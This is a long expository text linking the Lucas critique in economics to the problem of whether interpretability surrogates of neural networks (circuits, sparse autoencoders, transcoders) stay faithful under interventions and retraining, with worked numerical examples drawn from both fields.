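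Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence in them for the critique. They also ran a super exogeneity test on UK money demand, found that the critique failed there, and reported that many other studies had reached similar results for other relationships. A later meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found that studies disagreed, but the support for the critique vanished once it discounted models with questionable specifications. That result depends heavily on which specifications count as questionable.

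A Swedish tax scheme provides rare evidence for Lucas's argument. Firms could put part of their profits into an interest-free account at the central bank instead of paying tax on them, and the government released the money for investment during recessions. When demand fell, firms could therefore expect building to become cheaper soon. John Taylor, whose study Brainard and Perry summarise, found that investment in buildings barely followed changes in output while this rule was in force. The scheme became a permanent subsidy in the early 1970s, and by the late 1970s investment followed output much more closely. Lucas's argument predicts this change, although much else in the world economy changed in the same decade.

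### When the structural models were less stable

The obvious response to the critique is to build expectations into the model. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, a working paper they published in revised form in 2003, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested whether such models are more stable. They used US data from 1966 to 1997. In October 1979, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed how it set interest rates. It changed back in 1982, and Alan Greenspan became its chairman in 1987.

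Estrella and Fuhrer compared three small models, each with one equation for inflation, one for output and one for the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rule. The backward-looking model predicts inflation and output from their own past values and from interest rates. The forward-looking model derives its equations from the assumption that people plan ahead, so each variable depends on its expected value next quarter. The third is the forward-looking model with errors that persist from one quarter to the next, which improves its fit. They allowed the interest-rate rule to change and tested whether the other two equations stayed the same.

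| Model | Correlation of predicted and actual inflation, 1979–97 | p, break in 1979 | p, breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 | p, one break at an unknown date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Forward-looking | −0.90 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, persistent errors | 0.64 | 0.0015 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |

Here p is the probability of seeing at least this much apparent change if the coefficients were constant, so a low value is evidence of instability. The correlations come from models fitted only to data up to 1979.

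Both forward-looking models did worse than the backward-looking one, although economists had designed such models to remain valid when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer suggest that the models may have the wrong goals or constraints for firms and consumers, or may describe people's expectations wrongly.

Several details weaken the comparison. The simple forward-looking model failed the stability test only because the average levels of inflation and output shifted. Its other coefficients showed no significant change, but the model fitted so badly that the test had little chance of detecting one. For the version with persistent errors, correcting for the small sample raised one p-value from 0.0015 to 0.11. Even the backward-looking model failed when the date of the break wasn't fixed in advance. The results therefore show that a structural form doesn't guarantee stability, but not that reduced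 forms are generally stable.

### Low power and modest changes of policy

A statistical test has low power if it often misses a real change. An economist might estimate a coefficient separately before and after a policy change, each time with a standard error of 0.1. If the true coefficient moves by 0.4, a test at the usual 5% level detects the change about four times in five. If it moves by 0.1, the test detects it only about one time in nine. A finding of "no significant change" therefore means little unless the economist knows how large a change the test could have detected.

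Economists can check this by simulating an economy in which the critique is true by construction. Lindé (2001) did so in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, using a real-business-cycle model, which explains booms and recessions as people's best responses to shocks such as changes in productivity. The relationships in his simulated data changed substantially when policy did, but the super exogeneity test could not reliably detect the change in samples of realistic size. The lack of evidence that Ericsson and Irons reported could therefore be due to a weak test.

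Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, reached a different conclusion from a similar exercise. He used equations estimated from US data to simulate economies with varying degrees of forward-looking behaviour. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under one interest-rate rule, then 120 under another. The rules were based on estimates of the Federal Reserve's behaviour before and after about 1980. He fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and tested for a break at the known date of the switch, repeating this 5,000 times for each case.

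Across the 18 cases with forward-looking people and a real change of rule, the test detected a break 6% of the time at the median, and no more than 16% of the time in any case. It would report a break about 5% of the time even if nothing had changed. Rudebusch attributes the low detection rate more to the small size of the changes than to the test's lack of power, because the average fitted coefficients differed little from one rule to another.

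A simpler model in the same paper shows why. In it, this quarter's output depends on last quarter's inflation with a coefficient of

s(1 − m·g) / (1 − 0.95·n + s·m·h)

where s is the sensitivity of output to interest rates, m and n are the weights that people give to expected future values, and g and h are the strengths of the central bank's responses to inflation and output. Take s = 0.1, m = 0.9, n = 0.3 and h = 0.5. When the bank more than doubles its response to inflation, from g = 1.1 to g = 2.5, the coefficient moves from 0.00 to −0.16. If output is twice as sensitive, with s = 0.2, it moves to −0.31. In the hiring example the coefficient was proportional to the policy parameter, so it fell by two-thirds along with it. Here the policy acts through a weak link, and most of its effect on the coefficient is lost on the way.

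Rudebusch objects that Lindé's business-cycle model captures the movements of real economies poorly. But his own design favours small effects in some respects. Two of the pre-1980 rules respond too weakly to inflation to keep the simulated economy stable, so he strengthened them and the rules that followed by about 30%. He also left out shifts in average inflation, the kind of change that Lucas's Phillips curve example depends on and that was easiest to detect in Estrella and Fuhrer's data. In one of his simulated economies, the average estimated effect of interest rates on output more than tripled after the change of rule, from 0.03 to 0.10. The standard errors were 0.12 and 0.06, so a test was unlikely to detect the change.

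The usual break test assumes that random disturbances are equally large before and after the break. When they are not, the test can miss a real change. This is a further difficulty for tests on real US data, because output and inflation became much less volatile after the early 1980s.

Together, the tests give fairly good evidence that backward-looking equations for the US economy stayed stable enough for short-term forecasting through the policy changes of the period. The tests don't cover a policy unlike any in the sample. Rudebusch says that an equation that is stable across past shifts may still be unsuitable for judging rules outside historical experience.

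### Predicting a school subsidy in advance

A more informative test is to predict the effect of a new policy and then compare the prediction with the result of a randomised experiment. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) did this for PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The government had chosen at random which villages would receive the payments first.

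Todd and Wolpin built a model in which parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child goes to school. They fitted it to families in the control villages, and to families in the treatment villages before the programme began. No family in the data had received a subsidy, so Todd and Wolpin could not have fitted a curve of attendance against payments.

A prediction was possible because children who leave school can earn a wage, and wages vary. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000, its child could earn 300, and a subsidy pays 200 for attending school. The family has 1,200 to spend if the child goes to school and 1,300 if the child works. A family with an income of 1,200, a possible child wage of 100 and no subsidy faces the same choice. If parents care about the amount of money and not its source, the second family's behaviour shows how the first will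 respond to the programme. Todd and Wolpin's model is more elaborate, because it assumes that parents also look ahead to later years, but it depends on similar reasoning about costs that families already face.

The predicted effects of the programme tracked the experimental results. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data, since a model could reproduce attendance without subsidies perfectly and still be wrong about how parents respond to money. Random assignment means that the subsidy, rather than some other difference between villages, explains the gap between the groups. The authors then used the model to look for better designs and found a payment schedule that they predicted would raise schooling more at a similar cost.

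No experiment tested that last prediction. The successful test makes it more credible, particularly for schedules close to the real one, but is weaker evidence about a different type of programme, such as building new schools. The test also covers only one programme, and many incorrect models might have predicted its average effect.

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, instead used the experimental data to fit their structural model of the same programme. Fitting the model directly to families' responses to the subsidy should make its estimates more precise, but those responses can then no longer serve as an independent test of the model.

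### Building a new policy out of old shocks

Economists can sometimes predict the effects of a new policy rule without a fully specified structural model. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show how to do this using measured responses to policy shocks, which are departures from the existing rule. These shocks include both surprise changes in current policy and news about future policy.

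The firm in the earlier example hires 180 workers because it expects government orders to be 90 million above normal next quarter. If a new rule lowered that figure to 30 million, an economist who had never seen the rule in effect might still be able to predict the firm's hiring from its reactions to past announcements. If news of an extra 10 million next quarter once led the firm to hire 20 more workers, news of 60 million less should lead it to hire 120 fewer. That gives 180 − 120 = 60 workers, which is the right answer under the new rule.

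The general method works the same way over many periods. Let x₀ and z₀ be the paths of the economy and of the policy instrument after some event, such as a rise in oil prices, under the old rule. Let the matrices X and Z hold their measured responses to each policy shock. The economist looks for a set of shocks v such that the paths

x = x₀ + X·v

z = z₀ + Z·v

satisfy the new rule in every period. People then face the same expected path of policy as they would under the new rule, so they should behave in the same way.

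This avoids the Lucas critique because it includes the effects of changed expectations, but it needs strong assumptions. The economy must be close to linear, so that responses scale and add up. People must also respond only to the expected path of policy, not to the rule that produced it. Lucas's own model of the Phillips curve violates the second condition because the curve's slope depends on how erratic policy is, even when the average path is the same.

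The method also needs measured responses to news about policy at every future date, and economists have only a few such measurements. McKay and Wolf discuss what to do with limited evidence. An economist with few shocks may only be able to approximate the new rule, and the approximation gets worse if the rule calls for a path of policy unlike any that past shocks produced.

### Which changes a relationship survives

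Economists never settled whether structural models or reduced forms are better in general, and the evidence gives little reason to expect that they will. Backward-looking equations held up longer than some models built on optimising behaviour, but Todd and Wolpin's structural model predicted the effect of a subsidy, which no reduced form fitted only to the same families' attendance could have done. It is more useful to ask which changes a particular fitted relationship survives. The way to find out is to leave some interventions out of the fitting, predict their effects, and compare the predictions with the observed effects.

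Interpretability researchers can run this test far more easily than economists can. They can give a network the same input twice, once with an edit to its activations and once without, and repeat the comparison for thousands of edits. They can also test the surrogate on a different kind of edit from those used to fit it, which is a harder test than holding back a random sample of the same kind.

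## Formal conditions for a surrogate to survive an intervention

The economic arguments apply unevenly to neural networks. A network may receive unfamiliar inputs, or someone may edit its activations or retrain it, but only retraining closely resembles the situation Lucas described.

### Where the parallel with economics holds

When only the inputs change, the network computes the same function as before. If a surrogate fails on the new inputs, it never matched that function everywhere, but the mismatch didn't show up on the old inputs. For example, a straight line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 2 becomes increasingly inaccurate as x moves outside that range.

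Hurwicz's question applies to edits of activations. A surrogate is structural for an edit if it has a matching step to change and, after that change, correctly predicts the edited network's output. Later layers can respond to an edit in surprising ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical inference in interpretability, describes a "hydra effect", in which ablating a component hardly changes behaviour because redundant pathways compensate. The weights stay the same, although the effect can look like re-optimisation. The compensation was already part of the network's function, and a good enough surrogate could have predicted it.

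Retraining does re-optimise the network, since gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the new data, just as the firm adjusts its hiring to do best under the new policy. The analogy is imperfect because the firm looks ahead, while a training algorithm only responds to the data it gets. Training also starts from the old weights and may stop well short of the new optimum. How much faithfulness a given surrogate loses is therefore an empirical question, as it was for changes in the Federal Reserve's rules.

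*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpretability, compares studying deep networks to studying the weather or an economy, because all three have many small, densely connected variables. Weather is the better comparison for a network with fixed weights.

### A surrogate built on the wrong variable

Suppose a network predicts whether the next word of a text will be French or English. One internal variable, a, is 1 for French text and −1 for English. Another, b, is 1 for text with accented letters and −1 for text without them. In the data used to fit the surrogate, every French text has accents and no English text does, so a always equals b. The network's logit for a French word is 3a, which gives a probability of 95% after French text, while the surrogate's logit is 3b.

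| Situation | Network (3a) | Surrogate (3b) |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 3 | 3 |
| English text | −3 | −3 |
| French text, b set to 0 | 3 | 0 |
| French text, a set to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| French text typed without accents | 3 | −3 |

The surrogate fits the ordinary data perfectly, but it predicts that ablating b will cut the probability of a French word from 95% to 50%, whereas the ablation has no effect. It also fails on unaccented French, even when the network is not edited.

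A surrogate with the formula 3a gets every row right. Suppose someone retrains the network on bilingual chats, where the next word is in the same language only 60% of the time. The logit that minimises cross-entropy is now ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training reaches this optimum by rescaling the same variable, the network's formula becomes 0.41a. The surrogate still gives 95% after French text, but the network now gives 60%. The surrogate was structural for every edit in the table, yet after retraining it fails on texts it used to get exactly right.

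### Exact transformations and abstraction error

Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, use a definition that makes Hurwicz's requirement precise. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues had introduced it in 2017. It treats both the original system and the surrogate as causal models, or sets of equations with random inputs, and interventions replace some of the equations with constants. The definition also needs

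- a set I of permitted interventions on the system,
- a map τ that translates states of the system into states of the surrogate,
- a map ω that translates each intervention in I into an intervention on the surrogate.

The pair (τ, ω) is an exact transformation if, for every intervention i in I,

τ(system after i) = surrogate after ω(i)

where both sides are probability distributions. In other words, intervening on the system and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the surrogate. The map ω must also respect order, so that if one intervention extends another, its translation extends the other's translation.

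In the French example, let τ keep b and the output. The surrogate 3b is exact on ordinary text if I, the set of permitted interventions, contains only leaving the network unchanged, but it is no longer exact once I also includes setting b to 0.

Few useful surrogates are exact, so Dyer and colleagues measure how far a surrogate falls short. They define the abstraction error as

error = average of d(τ(system after i), surrogate after ω(i)), with i drawn from η

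Here d measures the distance between two distributions, and η is a distribution over interventions that reflects how much each one matters to the user. Suppose d is the difference between the two predicted probabilities of a French word, averaged over ordinary texts. If η assigns 99% probability to leaving the network unchanged and 1% to ablating b, the surrogate 3b has an error of 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045. If η assigns 100% probability to ablating b, its error is 0.45.

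In earlier work, Sander Beckers and colleagues took the maximum over interventions instead, which is 0.45 in both cases. The average suits people who know roughly which interventions they will make, while the maximum protects against the worst case. But with the maximum, a single intervention that both surrogates handle very badly can hide every other difference between them.

Dyer and colleagues also bound how often a surrogate with a low average error will be badly wrong. When d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and the system has finitely many states,

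chance that d is at least ε ≤ (average cross-entropy) / ε

The cross-entropy is easy to estimate by running the system and scoring the results with the surrogate. But it includes the system's randomness, so even a perfect surrogate of a noisy system scores above zero. The bound applies to an intervention drawn at random from η, so it gives no guarantee for any particular one.

### Lockdowns in a simulated epidemic

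Dyer and colleagues built surrogates of an epidemic simulator to see whether training on interventions helps. The simulator places people on a square grid, each susceptible, infected or recovered. At every step, a susceptible person with n infected neighbours becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.2 and two infected neighbours, this probability is 36%. Infected people recover with probability β, and recovered people become susceptible again with probability γ. A lockdown sets α to zero for five steps, starting between steps 5 and 10.

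The surrogates track only the number of people in each state. One type uses the standard differential equations for such an epidemic. Another is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. A third passes the output of the equations through a recurrent network. In each case, an additional small network converts α, β and γ into parameters for the surrogate.

Dyer and colleagues trained each type in two ways. The "observational" training used only runs that kept α, β and γ constant throughout, and the "interventional" training added runs with a lockdown. They admit these labels are misnomers, because they set the parameters by intervention even in the constant runs. The table gives the median mean squared error on new runs across five repeats, on a common scale.

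| Surrogate | Training | Error, test including lockdowns | Error, test without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Observational | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| Equations | Interventional | 8.2 | 18.4 |
| Recurrent network | Observational | 49.4 | 2.9 |
| Recurrent network | Interventional | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Combined | Observational | 18.5 | 2.5 |
| Combined | Interventional | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Without lockdowns, observational training gave the lower error for all three types of surrogate. Anyone who chose a surrogate by its fit to ordinary runs would therefore have picked the wrong version every time. In one example, a lockdown at step 7 sharply reduced infections in the simulator, but the combined surrogate with observational training predicted that infections would briefly rise and then return to about the level expected without a lockdown.

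In the observational runs, α could take any value between 0 and 1, so the training data covered low transmission. But α stayed constant within each run. A surrogate can therefore fail on values well inside its training range when they occur in an order absent from its training data.

Dyer and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on ordinary runs as minor. Error rose by about 40% for the two surrogate types with a recurrent network, but it more than quadrupled for the plain equations. The equations have no adjustable parts, so training could only change the mapping from the simulator's parameters to theirs. Probably no single mapping suited both ordinary runs and runs with interventions.

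The results are strong evidence that a surrogate should be trained on the kind of intervention it will predict. They are much weaker evidence about other interventions, because the test lockdowns had the same length and range of starting times as those in training. A longer lockdown or a vaccine would be a harder test. The simulated people also follow fixed rules, so none of them goes out more in anticipation of a lockdown. The observational surrogates failed Hurwicz's test even though there was none of the re-optimisation that Lucas had in mind.

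### Explanations as answers to causal questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. To guard against similar mistakes, the paper treats an explanation of a network as a surrogate that answers a stated distribution of causal questions, such as "What would the output be if this activation were zero?" An interpretability task then consists of

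- μ, a distribution over questions,
- E, the set of explanations allowed,
- D, a measure of the difference between two answers.

The risk of an explanation e is

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q), with q drawn from μ

This closely resembles the abstraction error, and several existing scores are special cases. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), for example, is 1 − L when μ is uniform over interchange interventions and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The framework also defines a task as identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

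Its worked example is a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The allowed explanations are the four circuits made from these nodes, and nodes outside a circuit stay at 0. If μ contains only ordinary inputs, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have zero risk. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}.

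We can also ask what happens when a single node is set to a fixed value. If A is set to 1 and the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because A lies outside it. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. This leaves only {A, B}, the circuit that the preference for simplicity had eliminated. When at least one allowed explanation is perfect, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but not enlarge it. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidates.

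### How many explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted equally good explanations of networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In it, they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They also found an average of 536 ways per circuit to label its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, or 45,543 labellings in total.

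They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, though not significantly beyond four gates.

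These are toy networks, and large language models learn far more tasks at once, which might reduce the number of ties. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only needs to predict and control behaviour and doesn't have to be unique. This is a good reply when the tied explanations agree about the planned intervention. In the two-node example, {A} and {B} agree on every input but differ on what happens when A is set to 1. Whether the tied explanations agree about the planned intervention therefore matters more than how many there are. A researcher can check by collecting several explanations that fit equally well, finding an edit on which they disagree, and trying it on the network.

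Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions that define it, and the explanations their evidence can't distinguish. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had established. For instance, a paper might show that ablating a circuit changes a behaviour and then call it "the" circuit for that behaviour, although other circuits might also produce it.

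They also argue that the average effect of an edit doesn't establish what the edit would have done on one particular prompt. That's true, but with a frozen network and a fully specified edit, a researcher can run the same prompt again with the edit. It is harder to tell whether an edit meant to change a concept such as honesty changes only that concept.

### Alignment maps that are too flexible

Allowing a wider range of explanations makes it more likely that several will fit equally well. Distributed alignment search rotates the activations before patching them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) considered replacing the rotation with any reversible function φ. To intervene on an activation h, they compute z = φ(h), replace the part of z that stands for one of the algorithm's variables, convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the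 network.

Under fairly weak conditions, for any network and any algorithm with the same outputs on the inputs considered, there is provably a choice of φ that aligns the two perfectly. One condition is that different inputs give different activations at each layer. Another is that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

Roughly, the proof works because φ can perform the algorithm's computation itself. The activation identifies the input, so φ can act as a lookup table, and φ⁻¹ can pick an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. For example, if an intervention removes the carry when the algorithm adds 17 and 25, φ⁻¹ only has to find an activation that makes the network output 32, even if nothing in the network corresponds to a carry.

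Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that this happens in practice. On the task of detecting whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both unmatched, non-linear maps reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights. On the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" or "John", they reached 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

The theorem doesn't extend to linear maps such as rotations. That is one reason to use only linear maps, but they could miss some information, because there is evidence that networks encode some of it non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They found that simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy as training progressed, so the complexity required may be informative even when the accuracy is not.

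A network with random weights is also a useful control. If a method scores as well on the random network as on the trained one, the score isn't evidence that training produced the proposed algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this control to probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from results on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

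### How far an average error carries over

A simple calculation limits how much worse a surrogate can get when the inputs shift. Let e(x) be its error on input x, which is never negative, and let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of that input before and after the shift. If no input becomes more than K times as likely, so that Q(x) ≤ K·P(x), then

average error after = Σ Q(x)·e(x) ≤ K · Σ P(x)·e(x) = K × average error before

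With K = 20, an average error of 0.01 can rise to at most 0.2. It reaches that limit if, for example, the surrogate has an error of 1 on 1% of the old inputs and no error on the rest, and the inputs it gets wrong make up 20% of the new inputs.

When an input had zero probability before the shift, no value of K is large enough, and the old average error does not limit the error on it. If a share s of the new inputs is of this kind and the error never exceeds M, the new average error is at most K times the old average plus s·M. In the same example, with s = 5% and M = 1, this limit is 0.25.

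For language models, K can be very large because the probability ratios of successive tokens multiply. If each token becomes up to 1.1 times as likely given the tokens before it, a 100-token passage can become up to 1.1¹⁰⁰ (nearly 14,000) times as likely.

The same calculation works with activations in place of inputs. Edits are especially difficult because setting a feature to zero may create an activation that no ordinary input produces, and a good fit to ordinary activations does not bound the error there. Bounding it requires further assumptions, such as how far the main directions of the activations rotate. Retraining also undermines the argument, because it changes e(x) itself.

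### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a statistical guarantee for SAEs. They derive an upper limit on the original language model's loss from the loss measured when the SAE's reconstruction replaces one layer's activation. They measure loss in bits per token, after averaging the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. This keeps the loss within a range of width Δ, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

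Before the test, they run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of web text and pool every feature that is ever among the 64 strongest. The surrogate may use only features from this pool. With N new test sequences, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

model's loss ≤ L + g + Δ·u + 2Δ·√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ·√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

The table shows the value of each term for layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

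| Term | Meaning | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss on the test sequences using the pooled features | 6.21 |
| g | Average size of the change in loss caused by reconstruction | 0.92 |
| Δ·u | Maximum penalty for the share u of sequences that need a feature outside the pool | 0.05 |
| Last two terms | Allowance for having a finite sample | 0.75 |
| Total | | 7.92 |

The model's measured loss is 5.29 bits, and a direct calculation without the SAE gives an upper limit of 5.50. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept a looser limit because they want to know whether the SAE preserves enough information to support any limit at all. They count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits. This is a low bar, since the certificate at layer 20 falls to 12.6 bits with enough data even though the reconstruction preserves the model's most likely next token only 36%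 of the time.

The total also counts most of the reconstruction damage twice, since L already includes it. For judging the SAE, g alone is more useful. Its share of the sampling allowance is 0.26 bits, so the true average change in loss is below 1.18 bits with at least 98% confidence.

The assumption of identically distributed data is needed only for the last two terms, which allow for sampling error. Without them, the inequality holds for the true averages on any distribution of text. The two terms come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent draws from a distribution is likely to be from that distribution's true average. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal apply it separately to L, g and u. The guarantee therefore covers only the distribution the test sequences came from.

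The feature pool can come from a different source because it is fixed before the test begins. A poor pool only makes u larger. When the pool was built from an eighth as much text, u rose from 0.3% to 25% and the total rose from 7.92 to 12.05 bits.

The bound from the previous calculation is too loose to make the certificate useful after a large shift. If some texts become 20 times as likely, the limit on the average change in loss rises from 1.18 to 23.6 bits, which is more than the largest possible change.

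Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tested corrupted text. Certificates for three models stayed informative with 15% of the tokens replaced at random, but not with every token random. They calculated a new certificate from new measurements each time, so these results don't show that the original guarantee carries over. The failure on random text is also little evidence about the quality of the SAEs, because when every token is equally likely, no predictor can have a lower average loss than a uniform guess. Even a perfect SAE would fail this test.

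Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive loss and don't extend it to the causal role of individual features. The only intervention they certify is replacing an activation with its reconstruction, but the same inequality could certify predictions about ablations. Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 pairs of a prompt and an ablation at random from a stated list, and the surrogate mispredicts 8% of the outcomes. The surrogate's error rate over the whole list is then below 9.3% with 95% confidence. The test gives no limit on the error rate for ablations that aren't on the list.

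## Toy models in which the true mechanism is known

Nobody knows the true steps behind a large language model's answer, so it is hard to check whether a surrogate follows them. Researchers can check this in very small networks, where they set the weights by hand or can examine every part. One surrogate that fits such a network closely but follows different steps is enough to show that a close fit doesn't guarantee the right mechanism, and researchers can usually find the cause. They can't tell from this how often the same failure occurs in large models, because they chose the network and the data to make the failure easy to see.

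### A transcoder that memorises a repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, studied a network that replaces every number in its input with its absolute value:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The network has two neurons for each coordinate, and each neuron responds to only one coordinate. Olah trained a transcoder to predict the network's output from its input, with a penalty on active features. In the training data, each coordinate was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder recovered the network's own neurons almost exactly.

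He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(s·(p·x) − b)

where s and b are learned numbers. The feature activates on p and outputs p. The network has no such mechanism, and it handles p exactly as it handles any other input. The transcoder's features for the first three coordinates also changed, so that they no longer activated on p.

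A simplified version, built by hand, shows what the transcoder gains and loses. It uses only the first three coordinates and nonnegative inputs, so the network returns its input. The memorising feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which adds equally to all three outputs. The feature for the first coordinate is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which adds only to the first output, and the features for the other two coordinates are defined in the same way.

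| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A faithful transcoder needs three active features on (1, 1, 1), while this unfaithful transcoder needs only one. If the data consist mainly of that input and inputs with a single non-zero number, it fits those inputs perfectly with fewer active features, but it fails on inputs that are rare in the data.

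A transcoder learns memorising features of this kind only when an input is repeated and active features are penalised. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the size of the penalty, their product determined how strongly the transcoder memorised. Web text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so transcoders for language models easily meet both conditions. However, language models probably memorise some passages too, and a transcoder should then have features for them. So a memorising feature in a real transcoder doesn't show whether the network itself has one.

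### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed correction uses the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At (1, 1, 1), the network and the hand-built transcoder have the same output but different slopes. Raising the first input by 0.1 changes the network's output to (1.1, 1, 1) and the transcoder's to (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because the transcoder's one active feature drives all three outputs.

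He added a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J(network) − J(transcoder)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices. In the hand-built example, the network's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere. Six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would cost too much, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results gives a cheap estimate. In Olah's experiment, the penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

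A transcoder could partly evade the penalty by using features that have very large weights but are barely active, since these have steep slopes and add little to some measures of sparsity. Matching the Jacobian perfectly also may not be desirable in a real network. If the network spreads a feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian includes small effects of those other things, which a readable surrogate should leave out. Olah asked readers to give the results no more weight than a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting.

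*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports the same kind of comparison for six transcoders of Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians matched the network's less closely than the Jacobians of a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons did. The gap was 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. Nearly all the agreement the transcoders achieved came from features that closely matched single neurons. So the mismatch in slopes also occurs in real models, but the measurement doesn't show that memorising features cause it.

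A surrogate with low error can also get the output directions wrong. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test model with known features, on which a transcoder reached a normalised error of 0.01 and an SAE 0.038. The average cosine similarity between learned and true output directions was 0.709 for the transcoder, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and 0.465 for the SAE.

### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

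Olah notes that single-layer transcoders are limited in how far they can diverge from the network, because each must reproduce its layer's true output in one step. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained, because a feature at its first layer can supply part of the tenth layer's output directly, with no features in between.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows the consequences in a network with hand-set weights. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

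e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If only one XOR is true, the four values sum to 1 and i is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT and a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the network's activations perfectly. The second-layer transcoder computed i from e, f, g and h, as the network does. In the CLT, no second-layer feature was active when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. Its first-layer features produced i directly from a, b, c and d, replacing the network's two-step calculation with a lookup table. Four of these features each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and another four detected cases in which one XOR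 was false.

Suppose a researcher runs the network with a and c true and b and d false, and sets e to 0 before the second layer. The remaining values sum to 1, so i drops from 1 to 0. In the CLT's circuit, however, i doesn't depend on e, so it would stay at 1.

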